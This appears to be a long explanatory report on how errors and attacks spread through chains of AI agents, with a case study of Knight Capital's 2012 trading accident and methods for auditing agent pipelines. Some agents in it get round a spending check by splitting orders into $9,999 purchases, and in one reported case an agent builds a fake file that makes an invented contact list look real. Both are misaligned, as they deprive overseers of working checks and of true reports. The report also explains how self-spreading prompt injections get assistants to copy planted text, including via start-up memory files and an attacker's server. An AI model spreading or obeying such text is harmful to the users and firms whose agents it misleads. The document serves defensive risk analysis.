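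When a tool failed, the model detected the failure and worked out the answer without it, but a hidden error, such as a false value that looked normal, gave it no reason to stop. In a separate test with four stages, the model never reached the right final answer after three of the four kinds of hidden error. Retrying didn't help because the false value was still there on the second attempt. The fourth kind was an unclear instruction, and the model guessed the intended meaning 30% of the time.

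The pattern was similar with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Opus 4.8. It also mostly held when the researchers presented the same sums as a loan application passing through four bank employees, although the model then recovered from only 70% of tool errors instead of all of them. A single model played all the roles, so the experiment doesn't show how several different agents would behave.

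When the model also received the correct earlier value and permission to fix mistakes, it recovered from 67% of hidden errors. With permission alone, it recovered from 8%, no better than the ordinary chain. The model rarely found an error without something reliable to compare against. A manipulated output is usually a hidden error of this kind, because the attacker wants it to look normal.

### The chance that something goes wrong in a chain

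Chen and colleagues placed each error by hand. To estimate how often a chain would go wrong in use, suppose that each of d stages fails with probability v, independently of the others. One stage works with probability 1 − v, and all of them work with probability (1 − v)^d. So

chance that at least one stage fails = 1 − (1 − v)^d

If each stage independently fails 10% of the time (v = 0.1), a chain of five stages (d = 5) fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41, or 41% of the time. With ten stages, the figure is 65%.

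The stages of a real chain may not fail independently, especially if they use the same model. The chance that at least one of the five stages fails is only 10% if any planted text that fools one stage fools them all, but it rises to 5 × 10% = 50% if no text fools more than one stage. The 41% estimate assumes independent failures, so the actual chance could be higher or lower.

Using one model throughout is much worse when an attack has to get past every stage, even though it may seem safer by this measure. If five stages each miss 10% of attacks, only one attack in 100,000 gets past all of them when their misses are independent, compared with one in ten when they all miss the same attacks.

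The formula also assumes that nothing repairs a failure. Suppose instead that each stage corrects a corrupted input with probability r. Then the chance of a corrupted output changes from one stage to the next:

new chance = old chance × (1 − r) + (1 − old chance) × v

If the chance starts at zero, with v = 0.1 and r = 0.5, it reaches about 16% after five stages. With r = 0 it is 41% again. OrchestraBench suggests that r can be close to 1 for an obvious tool failure and close to 0 for a false value that looks normal, so the average r over all errors would be a poor guide to what an attacker can do.

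The value of v also isn't fixed for a given stage, because an attacker can choose the wording that works best and try again after a failure. If each attempt has an independent 41% chance of success, at least one of three attempts will succeed 79% of the time.

### Text that makes agents copy it

In the attacks described so far, the planted text only has to mislead the agents that handle it. A self-spreading prompt also instructs each agent to copy the prompt into its output, where the next agent will read it. An early demonstration, Morris II, spread through email assistants that stored incoming messages and drew on them when writing new ones. Another, Prompt Infection, spread directly from one agent to the next.

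*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested whether such text could spread between assistants that have no contact with each other. Each simulated person had a private assistant, and people exchanged only ordinary files, such as reports or handover notes. An assistant that read a planted file might save the instructions in its memory and later put them into an unrelated document, which another person's assistant would read. The test covered 36 workflows with 3 to 12 assistants each.

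| Model | Assistants that adopted the attacker's goal | Runs that reached a first assistant | Runs that reached a fourth in a row | Estimated chance of continuing at each hand-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 80% | 24% | 0.71 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 78% | 44% | 0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 99% | 61% | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 100% | 76% | 0.98 |

If p is the chance of continuing at each hand-off, then

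share of runs that reach the hth assistant = share that reach the first × p^(h − 1)

For Luna and the fourth assistant, this gives 0.80 × 0.71³ ≈ 29%. The observed 24% is lower partly because some workflows ended while the text was still spreading. The estimate falls as the chain gets longer because one particular text is less likely to survive to the end, whereas 1 − (1 − v)^d rises because each added stage is another chance for something to go wrong.

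Whether the text survives along a single chain matters less when many assistants read the same file. In larger simulations with 30 assistants and three planted files, the text reached 60% to 80% of the assistants, even with Luna. A few popular files accounted for most of the spread, and one infected 14 assistants directly over 41 time steps. More than half of the infected assistants didn't pass the text on. Clearing an assistant's memory doesn't end an outbreak, because the next infected file can start it again.

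These results depended on the attacker's server. The assistants sent it each new document, and it inserted a fresh copy of the planted text. Without the server, assistants shortened and reworded the text until it stopped working, so a rule that blocks unknown servers would stop the most effective version of the attack. Developing the attack against Luna was also expensive, taking 4,002 trial runs. The researchers stopped trying against Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, so the result doesn't show that Grok would have resisted a longer effort.

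In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) saw the same rewording when agents passed on ideas in conversation. For example, a text promoting American dominance turned into a remark about the processors and operating system the agents ran on. Texts that included a request to be copied exactly survived much better, and some kept spreading at a steady rate over many hand-offs.

The spread also depended on where an agent stored the text. Agents that wrote it into the file loaded at start-up infected the next agent in 55% of attempts, compared with 17% for agents that kept it in another file. Most agents in the second group never mentioned the text.

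Susceptibility varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the text even when the researchers had put it into its start-up file, while GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions stopped the spread almost completely, and some warned agents persuaded infected ones to delete the text. Such warnings may also make agents cooperate less well. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which defences against spreading instructions had this effect.

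OpenAI found self-spreading prompts in June 2026 with GPT‑Red, a model it trains to attack its other models so it can fix their weaknesses. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) describes one that arrived by email. It told the assistant to answer in Spanish and quote the whole message in its reply, so the reply carried the instruction to the next reader. OpenAI had given GPT‑Red the extra goal of making its text repeat itself, so the finding shows that such prompts are possible but doesn't show that they arise often. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw no effects outside simulations.

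Evidence from real networks is limited but consistent with this. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts at self-spreading text, none very successful. When they built a small copy of the site, their usual texts failed there too. The agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the planted text before any agent passed it on.

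## Why did nothing stop Knight Capital's faulty trading in 2012?

On 1 August 2012, an outdated program at Knight Capital, a large US broker, bought and sold shares by mistake for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The accident involved no attacker and no AI. It lasted so long because no automatic limit could block the program's orders and staff looked for the cause while the trading continued. The case is useful for understanding attacks because the official record shows in unusual detail why the firm couldn't stop its own program in time.

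That record is the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which settled its case against Knight without the firm admitting or denying the findings. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a blog post about engineering failures, cautions that the order lists broken rules but doesn't explain why Knight's staff acted as they did.

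### How a retired program came back

Knight accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. A program called SMARS received customers' orders, known as parent orders. To fill each parent order, it sent one or more child orders to the exchanges.

SMARS once included a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counting step to an earlier point in SMARS without retesting Power Peg. After that, Power Peg could no longer detect when a parent order was complete. This did no harm for seven years because nothing started the function.

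In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to begin on 1 August. Its new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. A flagged order now started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

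If a customer wanted 200 shares, Power Peg would send a child order, the exchange would fill it, and Power Peg would send another, because it had no working count of the shares already bought. A different part of Knight's system registered that the customer's order was complete but didn't pass this on to SMARS.

### The morning of 1 August

The time given below for the exchange's call comes from a press report quoted on Slashdot. The other times come from the SEC's order and a New York Times analysis of trading volume, reported in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced).

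| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 8:01 am | An internal system emails staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sends 97 such messages before the market opens. |
| 9:30 | The market opens and the faulty trading begins. |
| By 9:33 | Trading volume is more than twice the recent average for that minute. |
| About 9:35 | The New York Stock Exchange calls Knight. |
| 9:58 | The excess volume peaks, at about six times the recent average. |
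| About 10:15 | Volume is close to normal again. |

Staff generally didn't read these emails when they arrived, because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts. Kitchen Soap points out that engineers everywhere get automatic warnings that they mistake for normal noise. The wording probably didn't help, since "disabled" sounds reassuring when it describes a program the firm had retired years earlier.

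When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held trades the systems couldn't match to a customer's order. But according to the SEC, their monitoring tool sent no alerts and didn't display the account's limit, so staff could tell that the firm had passed the limit only if they already knew what it was. The tool also fell behind during heavy trading and showed wrong figures. The account collected trades from several sources, which made it hard to find the faulty source. Bloomberg News' *Knight trading loss linked to dormant software* reports that staff went through eight sets of software before they found the cause.

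One attempted repair made things worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and flagged orders then started Power Peg on those servers too. Kitchen Soap notes that returning to the last working version is a common response to trouble after an update, and it probably looked safe here. But the rollback would have been safe only if the flagged orders had also stopped arriving.

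The SEC's order doesn't explain how the trading finally ended. The report quoted on Slashdot, which relied on unnamed sources, says the exchange called several times and then decided to shut Knight off. Volume fell sharply after 9:58, so most of the faulty trading may have ended well before the full 45 minutes had passed. Other traders were astonished that it lasted even half an hour. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues quote David Lauer, who had worked at a high-speed trading firm, as saying that even a delay of one or two minutes would have surprised him, because such firms usually have a command that stops everything at once.

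### About $10 million a minute

SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 trades per order. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's summary, states that SMARS sent over 4 million orders. The SEC's order gives that figure for completed trades and mentions only "millions" of child orders. The trades covered more than 397 million shares. They left Knight with about $3.5 billion of unintended holdings in 80 companies and a short position of about $3.15 billion in 74 others.

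Knight first estimated its loss at $440 million. WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results* gives the later figure of $461.1 million, of which $457.6 million came from the trading and the rest from related costs. Dividing the trading loss by the time gives

$457.6 million / 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million a minute

or about $170,000 a second. This is only an average. Volume grew over the first half hour, so the early minutes probably cost less and a quick stop would have saved more than the average implies. If the loss had built up evenly, Knight would have lost about $50 million by the time the exchange called.

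After the trading stopped, Knight still had to get rid of the shares, so its loss wasn't yet final. Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Sağlam (2021), in *Slow-moving capital and execution costs*, found that the stocks in which the firm built up large holdings rose by about 4% during the faulty trading, while those it sold short fell by about as much. Knight's own orders therefore raised the prices it bought at and lowered the prices it sold at. Prices took a day to return to normal. Goldman Sachs agreed to take over the shares at a discount. In total, Knight lost about 7% of the $6.65 billion it had bought and sold short.

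Most of the trades stood because the exchange cancelled only those made at least 30% away from the price at the start of trading, which affected six of the 140 securities it reviewed. The loss exceeded Knight's revenue for the previous quarter, which was $289 million according to The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012). On 6 August a group of investors rescued the firm with $400 million in exchange for most of the company.

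### What each missing control would have caught

Knight checked orders at several points before they reached SMARS, but had no adequate check on the orders SMARS sent out. The table lists the gaps the SEC identified and when each control could have helped.

| Missing control | When it could have helped | What it would have caught |
|---|---|---|
| A new test of Power Peg after the change to its code | 2005 | The missing count |
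| A second technician to review the installation | Late July 2012 | The server without the new code |
| Alerts that someone must answer, instead of emails | Up to 89 minutes before the market opened | The error on the eighth server |
| A comparison of orders leaving SMARS with orders entering it | The first moments of trading | Child orders for parent orders that were already complete |
| A firm-wide limit that blocks new orders | The first seconds or minutes | A position far larger than the firm intended |
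| Clear instructions on when to disconnect a system | After the first sign of trouble | Continued trading while staff searched for the cause |

The comparison of orders out with orders in would probably have limited the damage most. In its simplest form, a separate program allows another child order only while

shares already traded + shares in open child orders ≤ shares the customer ordered

Power Peg would have failed this test as soon as it tried to trade more shares than the first customer had ordered. The test doesn't require anyone to estimate how much loss is tolerable or foresee which part of the software will break. But it has to run outside the program it checks, because Knight had disabled Power Peg's own count without noticing.

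A limit on the firm's total position would have worked more slowly but against more kinds of error. The account that collected the unmatched trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to the system that sent orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so they would have reached that limit almost at once. At that rate, even a $500 million limit would have stopped the trading after about three and a half minutes, and a 7% loss on that amount is about $35 million.

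Elsewhere at Knight, one trading group already had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit. The firm had also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders too.

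Kitchen Soap objects to this way of reasoning. Anyone can name a step that would have prevented an accident after it happens, but this doesn't explain why the step seemed unnecessary at the time, and reviews and tests don't guarantee safety. The objection is strong against controls that depend on a person noticing something, since a second technician might have missed the same server and staff might have come to ignore alerts. It is weaker against an automatic limit, which would have worked whether or not anyone understood the problem.

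Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, use Knight as an example of the accidents that Perrow's theory predicts in tightly coupled systems. They also argue that well-run firms can reduce this risk, which the SEC's findings support. The combination of a moved count, a reused flag and a missed server was hard to predict, but Knight could have noticed beforehand that the router had no limits.

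### The Market Access Rule

US law already required controls of this kind. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange or a similar trading system. As the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) sets out, their controls must be "reasonably designed" to do the following, among other things:

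- reject orders that would take a customer or the broker itself past a credit or capital limit set in advance
- reject orders that look mistaken because of their price or size, or because they seem to be duplicates

The broker must keep these financial controls under its own direct control and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply.

The checks have to come before the trade because the software trades so quickly. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) gave the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Less than two years later, Knight's software completed about 1,500 trades a second.

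Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied with the rule, but the rule didn't prevent the accident. According to the SEC, the review mostly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself failed. The chief executive's certificate was also defective, because it stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying with the rule. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error.

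In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and to hire an independent consultant to examine its controls. This was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). Knight had lost that much, on average, in a little over one minute of the faulty trading, so the accident itself gave other firms a much stronger reason to improve their controls than the penalty did.

Kitchen Soap criticises words such as "reasonably" and "appropriate" because a regulator can decide after an accident that any control was inadequate. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) partly answers this. Brokers may choose their own limits but should be prepared to show why they chose them and how the limits meaningfully reduce the possible loss. The checks must also be automatic whenever an electronic system helps carry out the trade.

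### Which lessons apply to an attack

A way to stop the system without first finding the cause is just as useful against an attacker. Knight's staff lost most of their time on diagnosis and, without anyone deceiving them, returned to a flawed old version of the software. An attacker can make diagnosis harder by planting false log entries, as in the tests by Pasquini and colleagues.

The controls on installing and testing software carry over less well to attacks on AI outputs. An attacker who feeds a false headline to a trading agent doesn't need a missed server or a forgotten function, because the software works as its developers intended. Comparing the orders sent out with the orders received wouldn't help either. If the agent decides to sell 300 shares and the broker sells 300, the check finds no mismatch, because the error came earlier, in the agent's decision.

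Limits still help, but an attacker can stay below them. Knight limited the price of some orders to within 9.5% of the market price, and the SEC noted that this couldn't stop mistaken orders inside that range. An attacker who knew of such a limit could place orders priced 9% away from the market. An attacker facing a daily payment limit of $2 million could take $1.9 million a day, or $19 million in ten days if nobody noticed. The daily limit slows the theft, but the total loss depends on how soon someone detects it.

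Knight's accident was also easy to see. Its trades made up more than half of all trading in 37 stocks, and the exchange noticed within minutes. A careful attacker would avoid trading so conspicuously or would spread the trades among many victims. The 400 simulated agents that crashed a stock each sold only 300 shares, so a limit on each customer's orders could have let every sale through.

An attacker can also trigger an automatic stop deliberately to cause harm, as with automatic blocking by a firewall. At an SEC meeting two months after the accident, a speaker named Pastina suggested that exchanges could halt a broker whose trading volume passed a set threshold, according to Markets Media's *SEC addresses market technology*. Such a switch could have cut Knight off early, but anyone able to provoke a burst of orders from a broker could use it to shut out that broker's customers. Experts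 at the meeting generally supported these switches but warned against making them too easy to set off, according to BusinessTech's *Glitch kill-switches aren't a "big red easy button"* (2012). Stops can also deepen a fall across the market, as they may have done after the AP hoax. Min and Borch report that this happened in the flash crash of May 2010, when many trading programs halted automatically because their data looked unreliable.

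## How can an operator measure how tightly an agent pipeline is coupled?

An operator can map every automatic path from an input that outsiders can influence to an action that is hard to undo, then estimate how much damage each path could do before someone stops it. Counting the steps shows where a check is missing. But the potential damage depends more on what the last system is allowed to do and how long it takes to stop it, so a short path can be far more dangerous than a long one. There appears to be no published standard for this kind of audit, although its parts come from methods engineers already use.

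### The methods behind the audit

Coupling depth is the number of unchecked automatic steps from an outside input to an action that is hard to undo. This is a working definition that no regulator or standards body seems to use. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that the field had "no established standards or mature practices". A year later, the institute's *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* still called for new standards for evaluating such systems. The closest to a ready-made procedure is the Delegation Risk Framework's *Entanglement Audit Guide*, an informal checklist that allows two to five days for a system of medium complexity.

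Failure-mode analysis is the oldest of the established methods. An engineer lists the parts of a system and asks how each could fail, what would cause the failure, how anyone would notice and what would limit the damage. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) cites a procedure for this that the US Defense Department issued in 1980. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) extends the method to AI, where causes of failure include poor data, a changed tool and confusion about who should handle a problem.

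Failure-mode analysis works less well when the harm comes from how the parts interact. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) found that failures in agentic systems rarely stay within one component. In an attack such as the Grok theft, there may be no failed component.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding accidents of this kind. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' motion triggered the devices, and nobody could drive the cars off. Every device had worked correctly, but the ferries were stuck until enough tow trucks arrived.

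Thomas (2024), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, sets out four steps: decide which losses matter, model which parts control which others, identify unsafe control actions, and work out how each could come about. A control action is any command from one part to another, such as an order to a broker. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four ways in which one can be unsafe. They fit a trading agent well:

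| Unsafe control action | Example with a trading agent |
|---|---|
| A necessary command doesn't come | A false denial persuades the agent to keep shares in a company that really is collapsing |
| A harmful command comes | The agent sells because of an invented arrest |
| A command comes too early or too late | The agent sells before anyone can confirm the story, or the order to halt comes after the money has gone |
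| A command stops too soon or continues too long | The agent keeps selling after the company has denied the story |

Someone who looks only for harmful commands would miss the suppressed sale in the first row.

Leveson and Thomas report that STPA found every scenario older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. Leveson developed STPA, so this claim needs independent support, and an operator has little reason to drop failure-mode analysis. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* that STPA also doesn't estimate how much risk remains.

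In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapted STPA to software agents. They start with everyone the agent affects, ask what each person values, and turn each value into a possible loss. In their example, a calendar agent moves a work meeting that clashes with its user's medical appointment, and its email to colleagues reveals what the appointment is for. The calendar and the email program both work correctly, and no attacker is involved. An audit that listed only payments and trades would have missed this email, even though the disclosure is irreversible.

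An operator can combine these methods into one audit:

| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| List the possible losses and the actions that are hard to undo | STPA, as adapted by Doshi and colleagues |
| List the inputs and what each tool can do | The tool labels of Doshi and colleagues |
| Draw the automatic paths | Dependency graphs, as in Karim and colleagues and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* |
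| Find single points of failure and ask how each part could fail | Failure-mode analysis and Reid and colleagues |
| Measure how long people take to find and stop a problem | The "time to discovery" test of Reid and colleagues |
| Plant false items and break parts on purpose | Fault injection, as in both Gradient Institute reports |

A language model could draft much of this, but *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) argues that a model used for safety analysis also needs analysing, and applies STPA to such a tool. At the least, someone who knows the pipeline should compare the draft with the actual permissions and settings.

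### Drawing the map

Suppose a small investment firm manages 50 client accounts. A program scores the items on a news feed, a trading agent for each account decides on an order, and a broker carries out the order. Another agent reads emailed invoices and tells the bank to pay them. A chain of seven programs uses web pages to draft the monthly client letter, and an employee edits the draft.

News, invoices and web pages are the obvious inputs. File names, error logs and bug report titles are less obvious and often more dangerous, because people don't think of them as messages. A bug report title misled Cline's sorting agent, for example. Market prices also belong on the list, since anyone with enough money can move them.

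The list of actions should include anything the firm can't reverse by itself, such as a payment, a trade, a deletion, an email or a software release. Trades belong on the list even though the firm can buy back what it sold, because it has to pay the new price.

Doshi and colleagues propose labelling each tool with what it can do (such as read, write or run programs), whether its data are confidential and whether its output is verified. They want these labels to be compulsory in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, which has only a few optional labels. Until that happens, the operator has to add the labels.

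The operator then draws a line wherever one system's output can start or change another system's action. The diagram must cover shared files, memories and caches as well as messages. A diagram of only Cline's messages would have missed the link between its sorting agent and its nightly release job, which shared a cache.

Drawing the map is easiest when developers have fixed the order of the steps. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found such fixed workflows in 16 of 20 case studies. If an agent chooses its own tools, the map needs a line from the agent to every tool it can call, including those it has never used.

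To find the unprotected paths, the operator crosses out every independent check and the lines that pass through it. If an outside input can still reach a hard-to-undo action, the path between them is unchecked. The coupling depth is the number of automatic steps on that path. If a path includes a check, the count restarts after it.

The count needs a consistent rule, because otherwise splitting one program into three would triple the depth without changing the danger. A sensible rule is to count each system that acts on another system's output or on outside input. The invoice path then has a depth of two (the agent and the bank), the trading path has a depth of three (the scoring program, the agent and the broker), and the Grok theft had a depth of two (Grok and Bankrbot). If a path loops back on itself, as when an agent's trades move the prices it reads, the operator should count each system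 once and mark the loop separately.

Operators have little to compare these numbers with. *Measuring Agents in Production* reports that 68% of deployed agents took fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% took fewer than five. But these steps, such as tool calls, are within one agent's work. The survey is also a year old, and agents can now work alone for much longer.

### What counts as an independent check

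An independent check must not fail for the same reason as the system it checks. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft with a system for clearing smoke if a battery malfunctioned. In 2013, a battery malfunction shut down the unit that powered this system, so the safeguard failed.

A second language model that reads the same forged report isn't a fully independent check, because models often make the same mistakes. An employee who sees only the agent's summary isn't fully independent either. To approve an invoice properly, the employee needs information that the sender can't control, such as the firm's own record of what it ordered and the supplier's usual bank account.

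Agents can also get around a check without any attacker. In a hypothetical example from Reid and colleagues, one agent keeps a company's shelves stocked, while another limits spending and requires the finance chief's approval for orders over $10,000. The first agent then splits its large orders into purchases of $9,999. The approval step would still be on the map, but hardly any orders would reach it.

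Approvals lose value when there are too many of them. Doshi and colleagues note that people who get constant requests for confirmation stop paying attention, so the operator should record how many requests each person receives and how long they spend on each. An employee who approves 400 invoices in an hour spends an average of nine seconds on each, which isn't enough time to compare it with an order.

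A check also protects only the paths that pass through it, as in the risk model of Karim and colleagues. At the invented firm, a filter on the news feed wouldn't stop a forged invoice, and false news could still reach the trading agents if they also read social media directly.

### How much can go out before someone stops it

For each unchecked path, the operator should record five things:

- how often the last system can act
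- what its permissions allow
- which sources or models it shares with other paths
- the largest single action it can take
- how long it takes to stop

These figures give the exposure, meaning the total value of the actions that a false input could cause before the stop takes effect. If all the accounts share a source and act at the same moment,

exposure = number of accounts × largest order × rounds before the stop

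The number of rounds is the stopping time divided by the time between orders, rounded up because the first round goes out at once.

At the invented firm, all 50 accounts use the same news feed, and each may place one $20,000 order every minute, so one round of orders is worth 50 × $20,000 = $1 million. Suppose staff need five minutes to notice a problem, two to decide what to do and one to make the stop take effect. The agents send out $8 million of orders in those eight minutes. If an automatic halt takes effect after 30 seconds, only the first $1 million round goes out.

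| Arrangement | Rounds | Orders sent |
|---|---|---|
| Staff stop the agents after 8 minutes | 8 | $8 million |
| Staff stop them after 4 minutes | 4 | $4 million |
| 8 minutes, but each account may order only every 4 minutes | 2 | $2 million |
| 8 minutes, but the largest order is $5,000 | 8 | $2 million |
| A halt takes effect after 30 seconds | 1 | $1 million |
| A halt takes effect after 5 seconds | 1 | $1 million |
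| A halt after 30 seconds, and the largest order is $5,000 | 1 | $250,000 |

Halting in under 30 seconds gains nothing here, because every account has already placed its first order. To reduce the first round of orders, the firm needs smaller orders, fewer accounts on the same feed or a check before each order goes out. It could also spread the accounts' turns evenly over the minute. A halt after 30 seconds would then let through about $500,000, and a halt after five seconds about $83,000.

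The loss can be smaller than the exposure. If the firm lost 7% of the value of its orders, as Knight Capital did on its unwanted trades, it would lose $560,000 after eight minutes and $70,000 after one round. With a fraudulent bank transfer, the firm could lose the whole amount. The calculation assumes that the accounts can pay for every order. If each account held only $100,000 and could not borrow, it could pay for five purchases, and the exposure to false good news would be $5 million.

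The stopping time is the easiest figure to get wrong, because people tend to estimate how long it takes to press the stop button and forget the time before that. Reid and colleagues suggest giving a manager the results of a planted error and timing how long the manager takes to trace them to the source. A firm can stop its agents without finding the source, so it should also time a drill that ends when the last order has stopped. If the agents work at night or on weekends, the firm should run both drills then as well.

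### Why depth alone misleads

If the investment firm ranked its paths by the number of automatic steps, it would start with the wrong one.

| Path | Automatic steps | Worst result before anyone stops it | Can the firm undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page to draft letter | 7 | A false statement in a draft | Yes, by deleting it |
| News item to trade | 3 | $8 million of orders | Only by trading again at the new price |
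| Emailed invoice to bank transfer | 2 | Everything in the firm's bank account | Rarely, once the thief has moved the money |

Suppose the firm has $600,000 in the bank, and the invoice agent can pay up to $250,000 at a time. Three forged invoices sent on a Friday night could empty the account before anyone returned to work. The draft letter can do no harm until an employee sends it. Strictly speaking, it has no coupling depth, because a draft is easy to undo. But the same problem arises when comparing actions that are hard to undo, because a seven-step path to a $50 refund is less dangerous than a two-step path to a $250,000 transfer.

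A single step can cause a disaster. According to Leveson and Thomas, the Mars Polar Lander's software treated a false signal from the landing legs as a touchdown and shut down the engines while the lander was still 40 metres above the surface.

The risk model of Karim and colleagues supports ranking paths by their outcome. They calculate

risk = (F × R × E × S × A) / K

where F is how often the threat occurs, R how easily an attacker can reach the path, E how easily he can exploit it, S the severity, A how far the harm widens along the way, and K how well the controls work. The number of steps isn't a separate factor. Severity depends only on the path's final result, so a long path doesn't score higher just because each stage adds its own small disturbance. K compares the chance of a catastrophe within a set time with and without the controls. If a control cut that chance from 6% to 2%, K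 would be 3 and the risk would fall to a third.

The model's weakness is that someone has to choose most of these numbers. Karim and colleagues tested it on two simulated cases, and their warehouse robot received a risk score of about 2.6 million. The score has no unit, and they say such scores are useful only for comparison. For a path that ends in payments or trades, the exposure in dollars is easier to check and to explain to whoever must pay for a safeguard.

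Depth is still worth recording because a long run of automatic steps gives more outside inputs a chance to enter and makes it harder for staff to trace a bad result to its source. Recording the steps also shows where the operator could insert a check. But the operator should sort paths by exposure first, then use depth to compare those with similar exposure.

### Planting harmless false items

After mapping where a false item could travel through the pipeline, the operator can test whether it does. The operator replaces the real broker or bank with a test version, puts an invented item into a private copy of the input, and follows the item from stage to stage. The copy must be private because a false report on a public site could mislead other people's programs.

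An operator can follow the item with taint tracing, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends for agents. The software labels each piece of data with its origin and copies the label to anything later stages produce from that data. A simpler way is to include an odd detail in the item, such as an invented street name, and search for it in later outputs. But an agent may drop the detail and keep the false conclusion, so the operator should also run the pipeline without the item and compare the final actions, as Wang and Saxena did with their trading agent.

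Reid and colleagues describe how a small error could grow in an invented factory. A forecasting agent misreads sales of 10,500 units in a chart as 105,000. A purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent books overtime, and a delivery agent hires trucks. Reid and colleagues propose planting this error in an isolated copy of the system and adding up the cost of everything that follows. The total cost reflects how severe the damage is, while the cascade radius only counts the stages affected. One corrupted stage may waste $100 and another $1 million.

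A single run proves little, since a language model can respond differently each time. If the item gets through in none of n independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

at the usual 95% confidence level. For 20 runs this is about 14%, and it takes about 300 runs to bring it down to 1%. Even then, the result applies only to the wordings the operator tried, while an attacker will look for a better one.

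Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate from a simulation by a safety factor, because real conditions are usually harder. With a measured rate of 2% and a factor of 5, the operator would plan for 10%. This doesn't work if the test found no failures, because any multiple of zero is zero. The operator could multiply the upper limit from the formula above instead.

Operators can also add faults to the same test. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists missing agents, late replies, damaged messages and tools that contradict each other, and recommends measuring whether the system contains the fault, makes it worse or recovers. For a trading or payment system, the most useful fault to add is probably a frozen monitoring screen, because it tests whether the halt works when staff can't see what is happening.

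People who approve actions need testing too. The Gradient Institute suggests slipping known errors into their normal work and comparing how many they catch with how many reviewers catch when they have plenty of time. Suppose reviewers find 19 of 20 forged invoices without time pressure but only eight on a busy afternoon. The firm then knows that reviewers can spot the forgeries but miss them because of the workload.

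An operator should run the tests on a copy of the agents' files and memories and delete the copy afterwards, because planted items left in place can keep misleading the agents. In mid-2025, during a public experiment called the AI Village, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, looked for the list and created an empty file with a matching name, which the other agents took as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them that it didn't exist.

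### What an audit misses

An operator can't list everyone who reads its public outputs. If the investment firm posts its agent's market comments on X, it can map the pipeline only as far as the post. A stranger's program may trade on those comments, and its owner doesn't have to tell the firm. The firm can't calculate this exposure, but it can at least treat every public output as something a machine might act on.

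The strangers' trades can also feed back into the firm's own agents by changing the prices those agents read. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this kind of link through a shared environment "substrate coupling", and notes that a single organisation can't see the wider pattern its agents are part of. An audit of any one account in the simulated crashes would have found only a small exposure.

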